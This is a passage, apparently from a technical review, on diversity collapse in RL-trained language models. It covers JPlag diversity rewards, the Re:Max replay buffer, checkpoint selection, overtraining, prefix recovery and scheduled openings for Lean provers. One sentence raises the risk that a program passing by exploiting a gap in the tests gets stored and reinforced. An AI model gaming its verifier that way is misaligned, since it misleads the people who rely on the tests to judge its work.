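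With their settings and no earlier successes on record, the formula in the group of eight would receive a bonus of 0.034, and each loop would lose 0.009. Under Dr. GRPO, every valid program in that group has an advantage of 0.125, so the six loops together would still receive more than four times as much credit as the formula. The bonus can't exceed 0.1, which is too little to close the gap even for an extremely rare mode. This may explain why the bonus hardly changed PCMD on ModeBench, and a larger one might have worked better.

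### Rewarding structural difference in code

Le Bronnec and colleagues tested a reward for difference on ordinary programming tasks. They added λ times the group's JPlag diversity to the reward for passing programs. Each program's advantage from this extra reward is the group's diversity with that program minus its diversity without it.

Suppose JPlag gives each pair of loops in the group of eight a similarity of 1 and every other pair 0.3. The group's diversity is then 0.325, and each loop has a diversity advantage of −0.042. The failed program has the same advantage as the formula, +0.125, because this part of the reward does not depend on whether a program passes. When Le Bronnec and colleagues trained a policy on the diversity reward alone, JPlag diversity rose quickly and the policy stopped producing working programs.

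UCPO and the method of Hu and colleagues both rescale an existing advantage, so they have no effect when every program in a group passes and the advantage is zero. The JPlag reward works better in this case because it is a separate term and still favours the formula over the loops on a prompt that the policy has already solved.

The table compares policies trained with the ordinary correctness reward alone to policies also trained with the JPlag reward. The last two columns include only correct programs.

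| Model and dataset | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) | JPlag diversity | Effective clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 72.4 to 93.2 | 86.8 to 99.3 | 0.275 to 0.811 | 15.4 to 18.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeContests | 16.8 to 17.8 | 39.6 to 46.2 | 0.315 to 0.420 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, TACO | 24.0 to 27.4 | 48.9 to 60.2 | 0.274 to 0.549 | 1.7 to 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 79.1 to 90.0 | 90.8 to 99.2 | 0.275 to 0.921 | 17.4 to 81.2 |
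| Qwen3-8B, CodeContests | 17.4 to 20.3 | 45.6 to 47.7 | 0.279 to 0.397 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, TACO | 29.2 to 30.3 | 58.5 to 68.7 | 0.263 to 0.623 | 1.7 to 8.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, MBPP | 64.8 to 71.6 | 91.9 to 98.2 | 0.502 to 0.842 | 13.2 to 18.6 |
| Olmo3-7B, CodeContests | 14.5 to 14.3 | 41.2 to 41.2 | 0.335 to 0.382 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Olmo3-7B, TACO | 26.3 to 26.0 | 58.0 to 58.9 | 0.326 to 0.452 | 2.2 to 2.8 |

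Correct programs became more varied by both measures in all nine cases, so the gain doesn't come only from more varied failures. Pass rates improved most on MBPP and hardly changed when Olmo3-7B trained on the two sets of competition problems. Across five seeds for Qwen3-4B on TACO, average pass@100 rose from 51.2% to 59.0%, well beyond the variation between seeds. Average pass@1 rose only from 25.2% to 26.5%, which could be due to chance.

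On MBPP, a single program from the new Qwen3-4B policy passes more often than the best of 100 from the old one. A likely reason is that the diversity reward also acts when every program in a group fails. The verifier reward doesn't change the policy in that case, but the diversity reward makes it less likely to repeat the same wrong program and so more likely to find one that works. Le Bronnec and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

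The paper's shorter comparison of rewards suggests that pass rates can improve without a large increase in structural variety. A reward for using different words raised pass@1 on MBPP from 75.1% to 86.5% and pass@100 from 90.5% to 98.4%, but JPlag diversity rose only from 0.301 to 0.457. A reward based on embeddings barely helped and lowered JPlag diversity slightly, to 0.285.

It's also unclear how many new algorithms the policies learned. For one MBPP task, checking whether some subset of a list adds up to a target, three of the clusters were real alternatives: two forms of dynamic programming and a recursive search. But Qwen3-8B averaged 81 effective clusters on MBPP, and few beginner-level tasks have close to 81 different algorithms, so many of those clusters are probably the same algorithm with its code arranged differently. Le Bronnec and colleagues did find that the policies weren't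 earning the reward by writing systematically longer programs or padding their answers.

### Storing one example of each mode

With any reward that depends on fresh samples, a mode that stops appearing stops earning credit. Re:Max, the method that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, avoids this by keeping a separate buffer of valid outputs for each training prompt. One update works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 outputs for a prompt. The verifier rejects each output or returns its mode.
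2. The trainer calculates advantages for these fresh outputs with MaxRL. If R of the G outputs pass, each valid output has an advantage of G/R − 1 and each failure has −1. A success is therefore worth +7 when two of 16 pass, but only +0.14 when 14 pass.
3. If a valid output belongs to a new mode, the trainer stores it in that prompt's buffer. It ignores later examples of the same mode. A buffer holds up to 16 modes, and the trainer never removes one.
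4. The trainer selects the next nonempty buffer in a fixed rotation, which may belong to a different prompt.
5. It calculates the replay loss on that buffer and adds it to the fresh update with a small weight.

For a buffer B that holds one stored output e_c for each mode c, the replay loss is

L = −(1/|B|) · Σ_c [ln π(e_c) / length of e_c]

where |B| is the number of stored modes. Reducing this loss makes the stored outputs more likely. Dividing by length, measured in tokens, prevents a long program from dominating the loss just because it has more tokens. It doesn't make the modes equally likely, and each token in a long program receives a weaker push than each token in a short one.

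Equal weighting stops replay from favouring the modes the policy finds most often. In the group of eight, the fresh update reinforces the loop six times and the formula once, but the buffer stores one of each. From then on, each gets half of the replay loss, however many more loops the policy writes.

A buffer that kept every success would preserve the imbalance. If the policy had found 60 loops and one formula, loops would make up 60 of every 61 replayed examples. If we treat each mode as a single output, the replay loss would then be lowest when the policy wrote loops 60 times as often as formulas. If the two modes were weighted equally, the loss would be lowest when the policy wrote them equally often.

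In the softmax model, replay changes the logit of a stored mode at a rate of

λ(1/k − p)

where k is the number of stored modes, p is the mode's probability and λ is the replay weight. As p approaches zero, this rate rises to λ/k, while the push from the verifier's reward shrinks to nothing. Say the policy is valid 90% of the time, the formula has a probability of 0.001, and the buffer holds two modes. With the settings that d'Aliberti and colleagues used, replay raises the formula's logit about 30 times as fast as Dr. GRPO's reward does.

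They also prove that, in this simplified model with a fixed buffer, a stored mode's probability cannot fall to zero. But the guarantee is weak in practice. If the reward's maximum weight is ten times the replay weight and the buffer holds two modes, the theorem's lower limit on each mode's probability is less than one in 480 million. The push towards rare modes is a better reason to expect replay to work.

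### What replay achieved on ModeBench

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, Re:Max raised average pass@8 by 90% over Dr. GRPO and produced 1.9 times as many effective modes. Policies trained with Dr. GRPO had collapsed to little more than one effective mode per prompt, so those trained with Re:Max still had only about two.

Re:Max differs from Dr. GRPO both in how it computes advantages for fresh samples and in its use of replay. To measure the effect of replay alone, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared MaxRL and Dr. GRPO with versions that add the same replay loss, called Re:Max and Re:Dr. The figures below are average gains from adding replay.

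| Model | pass@8, Dr. GRPO | PCMD, Dr. GRPO | pass@8, MaxRL | PCMD, MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.337 | +0.294 | +0.307 | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.442 | +0.271 | +0.133 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.279 | +0.134 | +0.154 | +0.088 |

More sampling didn't have the same effect as replay. D'Aliberti and colleagues gave the smallest model 50% more fresh outputs under Dr. GRPO, either by training longer or by using larger groups. Average pass@8 stayed near 0.43 and PCMD stayed below 0.02, compared with 0.75 and 0.38 under Re:Dr. Replay added only 2.4% to the time spent on training updates.

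Equal weighting accounts for part of the gain. Compared with replay that weights modes by how often they appear in fresh samples, equal weighting produced an average of 0.32 more modes per prompt in eight responses, not counting the first. Average pass@8 was about the same, though the uncertainty was wide. Most of the extra modes came from graph colouring, Countdown and PantryPlan.

Storing only the first success for each prompt raised average PCMD from 0.004 with no replay to 0.218, and a full buffer raised it to 0.372. The first success may often belong to a different mode from the one that later takes over, so replaying it would keep a second mode in use. Replay also helps the policy keep producing valid outputs, so more prompts count towards PCMD.

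Earlier replay methods don't necessarily balance modes. RLEP, for example, trains on a fixed collection of successful outputs. In the version that d'Aliberti and colleagues built for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the collections held barely more than one mode per prompt. When they let the policy add its own successes during training, PCMD improved only about a third as much as under Re:Dr.

The table compares these methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B. GAPO rewards valid outputs whose modes are rare within the current group, while SetPO rewards outputs that make the group more varied in meaning.

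| Method | Average gain in PCMD over Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|
| Re:Dr | 0.368 |
| Re:Max | 0.320 |
| GAPO | 0.225 |
| Replay of one success per prompt | 0.214 |
| RLEP with the policy's own successes | 0.129 |
| SetPO | 0.066 |
| UCPO | 0.02 or less |
| Bonus based on mode counts | 0.02 or less |

GAPO beat replay on PantryPlan, where it raised PCMD by 0.653. The base model's answers there were already varied, so a group of 16 could contain many modes for GAPO to reward. GAPO had much less effect on tasks where the groups contained few alternatives. UCPO may have done poorly because it has no effect when every output in a group passes or every output fails. Under Dr. GRPO, such groups made up 64% to 98.5% of the total, depending on the task.

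However, the comparison probably favours replay. D'Aliberti and colleagues didn't tune the competing methods for ModeBench, and replay trains with mode labels based on the same definition they used to score the results. UCPO doesn't use those labels. Anyone training on ordinary code would have to get the labels from a structural rule or a language model, and any labelling mistakes would carry over into training.

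Results for the larger Qwen2.5-7B, with one seed per task, are also less consistent. On graph colouring, Re:Max ended with a pass@8 of 0.818, compared with 0.396 under MaxRL, and a PCMD of 0.353, compared with 0.055. On MathIR, where MaxRL had stopped producing valid answers, Re:Max reached a pass@8 of 0.744 but a PCMD of only 0.017, so replay had kept the policy able to solve the problems but had not preserved different ways to solve them. On PantryPlan, Re:Max had a slightly higher pass@8 and a slightly lower PCMD than MaxRL.

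The evidence on human-written programming problems is limited. D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on eight problems from the competition site Codeforces, each with many acceptable outputs. Replay raised the share of valid programs during training by 1.4 percentage points under both Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. They don't report whether the valid programs became more varied with replay.

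### A mode must be found before it can be kept

Re:Dr's buffers for Qwen2.5-0.5B held an average of 1.15 to 6.88 modes per prompt, depending on the task, although some Python prompts have more than a thousand. If the policy finds only the loop, replay will keep training it on the loop. Each buffer also holds at most 16 modes, so any beyond that are not replayed, however useful they might be. Because replay depends on what the policy has already found, it makes sense that a KL penalty did better on tasks where the base model was already diverse.

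A reward for difference can encourage a search for new modes, but it may reward reworded or rearranged code instead. A reward that compares only the outputs in one group also doesn't account for earlier outputs. A policy could use loops and formulas in one batch, then recursion and lookup tables in the next, and earn a diversity reward each time without ever using more than two methods at once. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of rarity doesn't extend beyond the current group. A running count or a replay buffer carries information from one batch to the next.

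Penalising similarity doesn't always help. Si and colleagues trained a policy that ended up drawing on two common ideas in 119 of its 128 research proposals. They also tried penalising similar proposals and saw no clear early gain, perhaps because their reward depended mostly on whether the code ran.

Widening the range of modes is useful only if the added modes are worth having. Re:Max trains on a slow algorithm as much as on a fast one if both pass the tests. If a program passes by exploiting a gap in the tests, the trainer may store it as a new mode and keep training on it for the rest of the run, because nothing is ever removed from a buffer. D'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a distinct solution may be risky or costly even when the verifier accepts it.

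They did find one practical benefit. After drawing four valid answers from each policy, they removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of the four still worked. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one did by 19.7 percentage points on graph colouring, 9.8 on PantryPlan, 9.6 on Countdown and 7.7 on the Python tasks, but only 0.1 on MathIR. When they removed two options at once, Re:Max scored 4.9 points lower than MaxRL on Countdown.

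## When should training stop, and can lost outputs be recovered afterwards?

Replay helps only if the trainer starts it before a solution disappears. If a finished run has lost variety, the trainer can still return to an earlier checkpoint or try to get more varied outputs from the final policy. The best checkpoint depends on the use. A late checkpoint is usually best for someone who takes one answer per prompt, because it tends to have the highest validity. For searching through many candidates, generating test cases or building a synthetic training set, the best checkpoint is the one that produces the most distinct valid outputs at the number of samples the user plans to draw.

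### One answer or many

These two checkpoints can be far apart, as Zhou and Li (2026) found in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown arithmetic task, which requires combining three or four numbers into an expression that reaches a target. Because a solver can list every valid expression for a problem, they could measure coverage, the share of all valid expressions that appear among 320 samples (distinct@320 divided by the number of modes). They averaged coverage over 150 held-out problems.

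| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 0.129 | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage more than triples by step 50, while the policy is still learning the answer format. From step 50 to step 150, validity rises sixfold but coverage falls by more than half. Of these checkpoints, step 150 is best for a single answer and step 50 is best for 64 samples or more, both earlier than the last checkpoint.

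Part of the fall comes from problems that the policy stopped solving. But on the 58 problems that it solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. The 256-token limit on answers in this evaluation is another possible cause, because only 29% of the outputs at step 275 contained a readable answer. However, Zhou and Li report the same trade-off at other limits. In a second run, a public series of GRPO checkpoints, coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268 as pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429.

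An early checkpoint requires more checking for each valid answer. At step 50, 320 samples contain about 16 valid answers on average, compared with about 91 at step 275. The early checkpoint is therefore a good choice when outputs are quick to check, but a poor one when each check takes an hour of simulation.

For synthetic data, the extra variety can outweigh that drawback. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown solutions written by the solver, and the model's coverage rose from 0.471 with one solution per training problem to 0.766 with eight.

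### Monitoring a run

A trainer can find the right checkpoint only by measuring for it during the run. A workable procedure is:

1. Set aside prompts that the policy will never train on. Fix the rule for grouping outputs into modes, the temperature, the length limit and K. K should match the intended use, since the peak can move with it.
2. At regular intervals, save the checkpoint and draw the same number of samples for every prompt. On ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew four groups of eight for each of 128 prompts after every half pass through the training data.
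3. Plot validity and PCMD as separate curves, with distinct@K beside them. To compare PCMD at two checkpoints, use only the prompts that have at least two valid samples at both.
4. Repeat the run with several seeds and plot an interval over seeds. Samples from a single run can't show how much another run would differ.
5. Choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck.

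Drawing more than K samples per prompt gives a steadier estimate. If N samples contain n_c examples of mode c, then

distinct@K = Σ_c [1 − C(N − n_c, K) / C(N, K)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 32 samples contain 12 failures and three modes with 14, 5 and 1 examples. The estimate of distinct@8 is 1.00 + 0.79 + 0.25, or 2.03, and PCMD is 0.47.

Distinct@K may still be rising when PCMD falls, so a falling PCMD alone is not a reason to stop training. If distinct@K has fallen over several evaluations in most seeds while validity keeps improving, the run has probably passed its peak for that K. If validity is falling too, the policy may be collapsing, and the trainer should inspect the outputs first. The trainer can recognise a peak only after it has passed, so they need to keep earlier checkpoints.

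### Training on problems that are already solved

Many training schedules seem to continue well past the point where training helps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but validation pass@1 levelled off at about 72%. Over the whole run, the weight of problems solved in seven or eight of the eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

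On two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, the last three-quarters of training (15 epochs) raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Stopping early had a larger downside with another training method, which gives failures more weight than successes. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
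|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5, 96.2 | 28.5, 78.5 | 24.4, 80.9 |
| 5 epochs | 74.0, 96.6 | 36.3, 77.4 | 36.0, 79.4 |
| 10 epochs | 75.6, 96.0 | 37.3, 74.9 | 37.6, 78.3 |
| 20 epochs | 76.5, 94.4 | 38.5, 73.7 | 38.9, 77.9 |

Stopping after five epochs left pass@1 two to three points lower and pass@256 one to four points higher than continuing to train. Whether to stop then depends on which metric matters more to the trainer.

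Yuan and colleagues explain the loss by the diminishing benefit of making valid outputs more likely. Raising a problem's success probability p by a small amount raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 1, so further updates on the problem can't improve it, but they can still concentrate the policy. To test this, they trained each policy only on problems within one band of observed success. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts lifted pass@256 above the base model's on both of the difficult benchmarks they tested. Bands with more successes tended to produce larger declines.

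GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails. Yuan and colleagues instead gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean, so the update made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for all other outputs.

The claim that one observed success is conclusive is too strong, since the success may have been lucky. A problem that the model solves with probability 0.005 per attempt has a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, yet its pass@256 is only 0.72.

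For someone who wants variety, the more important limit is that pass@k saturates much earlier than distinct@K. With ten equally likely modes and P = 1/8, pass@256 is practically 1, but distinct@16 is only 1.8. If P rose to 0.60 with the shares unchanged, distinct@16 would reach 6.3. A trainer who dropped every prompt after its first success would lose that growth, and therefore has to use distinct@K and PCMD to decide when to stop training on a prompt. Yuan and colleagues measured neither, and their experiments cover one training set and models of about seven billion parameters.

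### Erased, or merely unlikely?

If the best checkpoint is gone, recovering the missing solutions depends on whether the final policy can still produce them. When a solution never appears among several hundred samples, the policy may have lost the ability to write it, or may still be able to complete it if given the first few lines.

Zhou and Li separated the two possibilities by grouping each problem's valid expressions by their first number and operator, which they call the entrance. The probability of solving a problem through a given entrance is the probability of choosing that entrance multiplied by the probability of finishing correctly from there. They first scored 1,530 solver-written solutions under the policies at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 up to the first operator, which is about a 90-fold drop in probability per token.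 After the operator, it fell by 0.28, which is a drop in probability of roughly a quarter per token.

They then supplied the entrance as a minimal prefix, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and left all later choices to the policy. At step 275, the policy solved the problem through that entrance 1.8% of the time without the prefix and 21.2% with it.

That jump alone doesn't show that training had hidden anything, because the same prefix raised the rate by a similar factor at step 50, from 0.9% to 11.3%. Finishing from a given start is always easier than having to choose the start as well. Better evidence is that the success rate with the prefix nearly doubled between the two checkpoints, while the policy was choosing from fewer starts without the prefix.

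The most direct test used 28 entrances that had led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. When given these entrances as prefixes, the late policy completed them 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the early policy. The interval for the difference runs from −8 to +19 percentage points, so the late policy was about as capable of completing these solutions as the early one, even though it had become very unlikely to start them.

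Recovering lost outputs by sampling alone would be slow. If a policy chooses an entrance once in 10,000 attempts and finishes correctly from there half the time, it needs 20,000 samples on average for one success, compared with two if the entrance is supplied.

A policy can lose all its solutions to a problem in the same way. Zhou and Li counted 33 problems that the policy had solved at step 50 but did not solve at step 275, even with 2,048 samples per problem. When they inserted a workable entrance into the policy's own failed attempts, it completed that route 17.6% of the time on the 32 problems where this was possible. When they inserted nothing, the policy still reached some valid answer 11.7% of the time, which is surprising for problems with no success in 2,048 attempts. The length limit may have cut off some of the original attempts, in which case part of the recovery came from letting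 the policy continue.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) checks for truncation on 33 competition mathematics problems that a base model had solved but that DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained from it by reinforcement learning, missed in all 128 attempts. Of the 4,224 failed outputs, 99.1% ended naturally with a properly formatted answer, so truncation doesn't explain the failures. Chance might explain a few, because the base model had solved these problems only rarely, and a model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

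Lost programs may be harder to recover than lost Countdown expressions, because a Countdown solution has only 6 to 10 tokens left after the entrance. Zhou and Li also tested recovery on two sets of math problems by giving the trained model first calculations that the base model had used and the trained model had not. The trained model then reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500. That is encouraging for longer outputs, but a model can recover more easily from an odd first calculation in prose than from a badly chosen data structure in a program.

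### Borrowing from an earlier checkpoint

If the early weights still exist, the trainer can combine them with the late ones. Zhou and Li tried this in the upper part of the network, replacing the weights in layers 20 to 28 with a weighted average:

θ = (1 − w)·θ_275 + w·θ_50

where w sets how much of the step-50 policy to bring back. They tuned their methods on 50 problems and tested them on the other 100, with 64 samples per problem.

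| Method | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Step-275 policy | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Prompt asking for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Weights averaged in layers 20 to 28 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Half the samples from each checkpoint | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Averaging the weights raised coverage by 37%, and the interval for the change in pass@1 rules out a loss of more than about one percentage point. Averaging takes little compute because it needs no further training. But the result comes from one training run, and most of the coverage the policy had at step 50 was still missing.

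Splitting the samples between the two checkpoints nearly doubled coverage. The split had a lower pass@1, but that matters little if a verifier discards the failures. The comparison does not include taking all 64 samples from step 50, which might have done as well or better.

### More samples, more heat, more models

Drawing more samples, the simplest remedy, helped little in the Countdown run. At step 275, increasing the number of samples from 64 to 256 raised the share of problems solved only from 37.6% to 38.5%.

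D'Aliberti and colleagues took this much further with GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing 512 answers for each of 480 ModeBench problems (32 problems per task at each of three difficulty levels). On the Python factor tasks, the model found an average of 3.75, 1.44 and 1.34 distinct valid modes at the three levels, out of averages of about 222, 336 and 355. At the two harder levels, doubling the samples from 256 to 512 added at most 0.07 modes. At that rate, reaching an average of two modes at the second level would take at least eight more doublings, or about 131,000 samples per problem. The model found more modes on PantryPlan, averaging between 4.88 and 6.91, and the last doubling added 0.6 to 0.7.

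D'Aliberti and colleagues tested only the finished commercial model, with no earlier checkpoint for comparison, so these figures don't measure what RLVR did to GPT-5.6 Sol. The concentration could have come from any stage of its training or from the prompts. The prompt has some influence, since more neutral wording on the MathIR algebra tasks added about 0.87 modes among eight correct answers from the same model. The Python prompts at the two harder levels also included a working example, which the model may have imitated. Turning off explicit reasoning lowered PCMD from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol but raised it from 0.154 to 0.364 for xAI's Grok 4.3.

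Raising the temperature makes unusual openings more likely, but it also makes errors more likely. Temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, so odds of 1,000 to 1 against an unusual opening become about 32 to 1 at T = 2. The same change applies to every later token, including those where only one choice is right. Suppose a program has 100 such tokens, each with one wrong alternative, and the policy gets each one right 99.9% of the time at T = 1. The whole program is then right 90% of the time at T = 1, 37% at T = 1.5 and 4% at T = 2.

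The effect of raising the sampling temperature varies a good deal between models. With reasoning turned off, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's temperature from 0 to 2 increased distinct@8 from 0.67 to 1.15 but reduced the share of valid answers from 62.1% to 55.9%. For Kimi K3, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 cut the share of valid answers from 96.6% to 21.3%, mostly because answers ran into the length limit, and halved distinct@8. Temperature did almost nothing for the small Qwen2.5-0.5B policies that d'Aliberti and colleagues had trained with Dr. GRPO. Across six settings from 0.5 to 2.0, the highest PCMD on any task with enough valid answers to measure it was 0.021.

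Mixing two models helps if they have settled on different solutions. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven commercial models, comparing eight answers from one model with four from each model in the pair. Every mixture contained more distinct valid modes than the average of its two members, by 0.12 to 0.27. But only 10 of the 21 mixtures beat their more varied member, so using that model alone would often have worked as well.

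### Supplying the first step to a theorem prover

The prefix test suggests dividing samples among different openings. On Countdown, Zhou and Li split the late policy's attempts evenly among the openings that could lead to a solution, and coverage rose by 0.077 over ordinary sampling with the same token budget. At step 50, when the policy still varied its own openings, the same split made no clear difference. The method needs a source of openings, which in this experiment was a solver that already had the answers.

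Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tried a version that needs no such knowledge. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a proof is a series of commands called tactics. Burton tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on 244 theorems, comparing ordinary sampling with the same fixed schedule of 15 proof openings for every theorem. Most of the openings were common tactics.

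| Theorems solved | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Scheduled openings | 55 | 58 | 60 |

Ordinary sampling solved no new theorems between 32 and 64 attempts. But the schedule solved only two more over the same range, and Burton ran the larger budgets with a single seed. The gap between the two rows is better supported. Over three seeds at 16 attempts, ordinary sampling solved an average of 36.7 theorems and the schedule solved 49.0.

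The benefit came from the content of the openings. At 16 attempts, the model solved 38 theorems with reworded instructions, the same as with ordinary sampling, 25 with irrelevant comments added, and 48 with comments that suggested a tactic in plain English. Some of the supplied tactics can finish an easy proof on their own, but in 21 of the 24 newly solved theorems that Burton checked, the model had to add a substantial continuation.

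The prover's own openings were narrow. Burton found that it began every recorded attempt with the same tactic on 120 of the 244 theorems. Some of those theorems had only a few attempts because the search stopped at the first valid proof. But even if all 42 solved theorems were among the 120, the prover began all 64 attempts with the same tactic on at least 78 of the 202 unsolved ones.

Burton attributes the narrowness to reinforcement learning, but the evidence for that is weak. The corresponding base model proved no theorems, so there is no way to compare the variety of its proofs before and after training. Goedel-Prover, which had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, also stopped improving, with 90 theorems proved at both 16 and 32 attempts. With the scheduled openings, it proved 10 fewer theorems on average over three seeds. Burton acknowledges that the openings may help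 weaker provers more, whatever their training. The experiment also counts only whether a theorem has at least one proof, so it shows that different openings can help the model prove theorems it had failed to prove, but not how many different proofs it could write for each.
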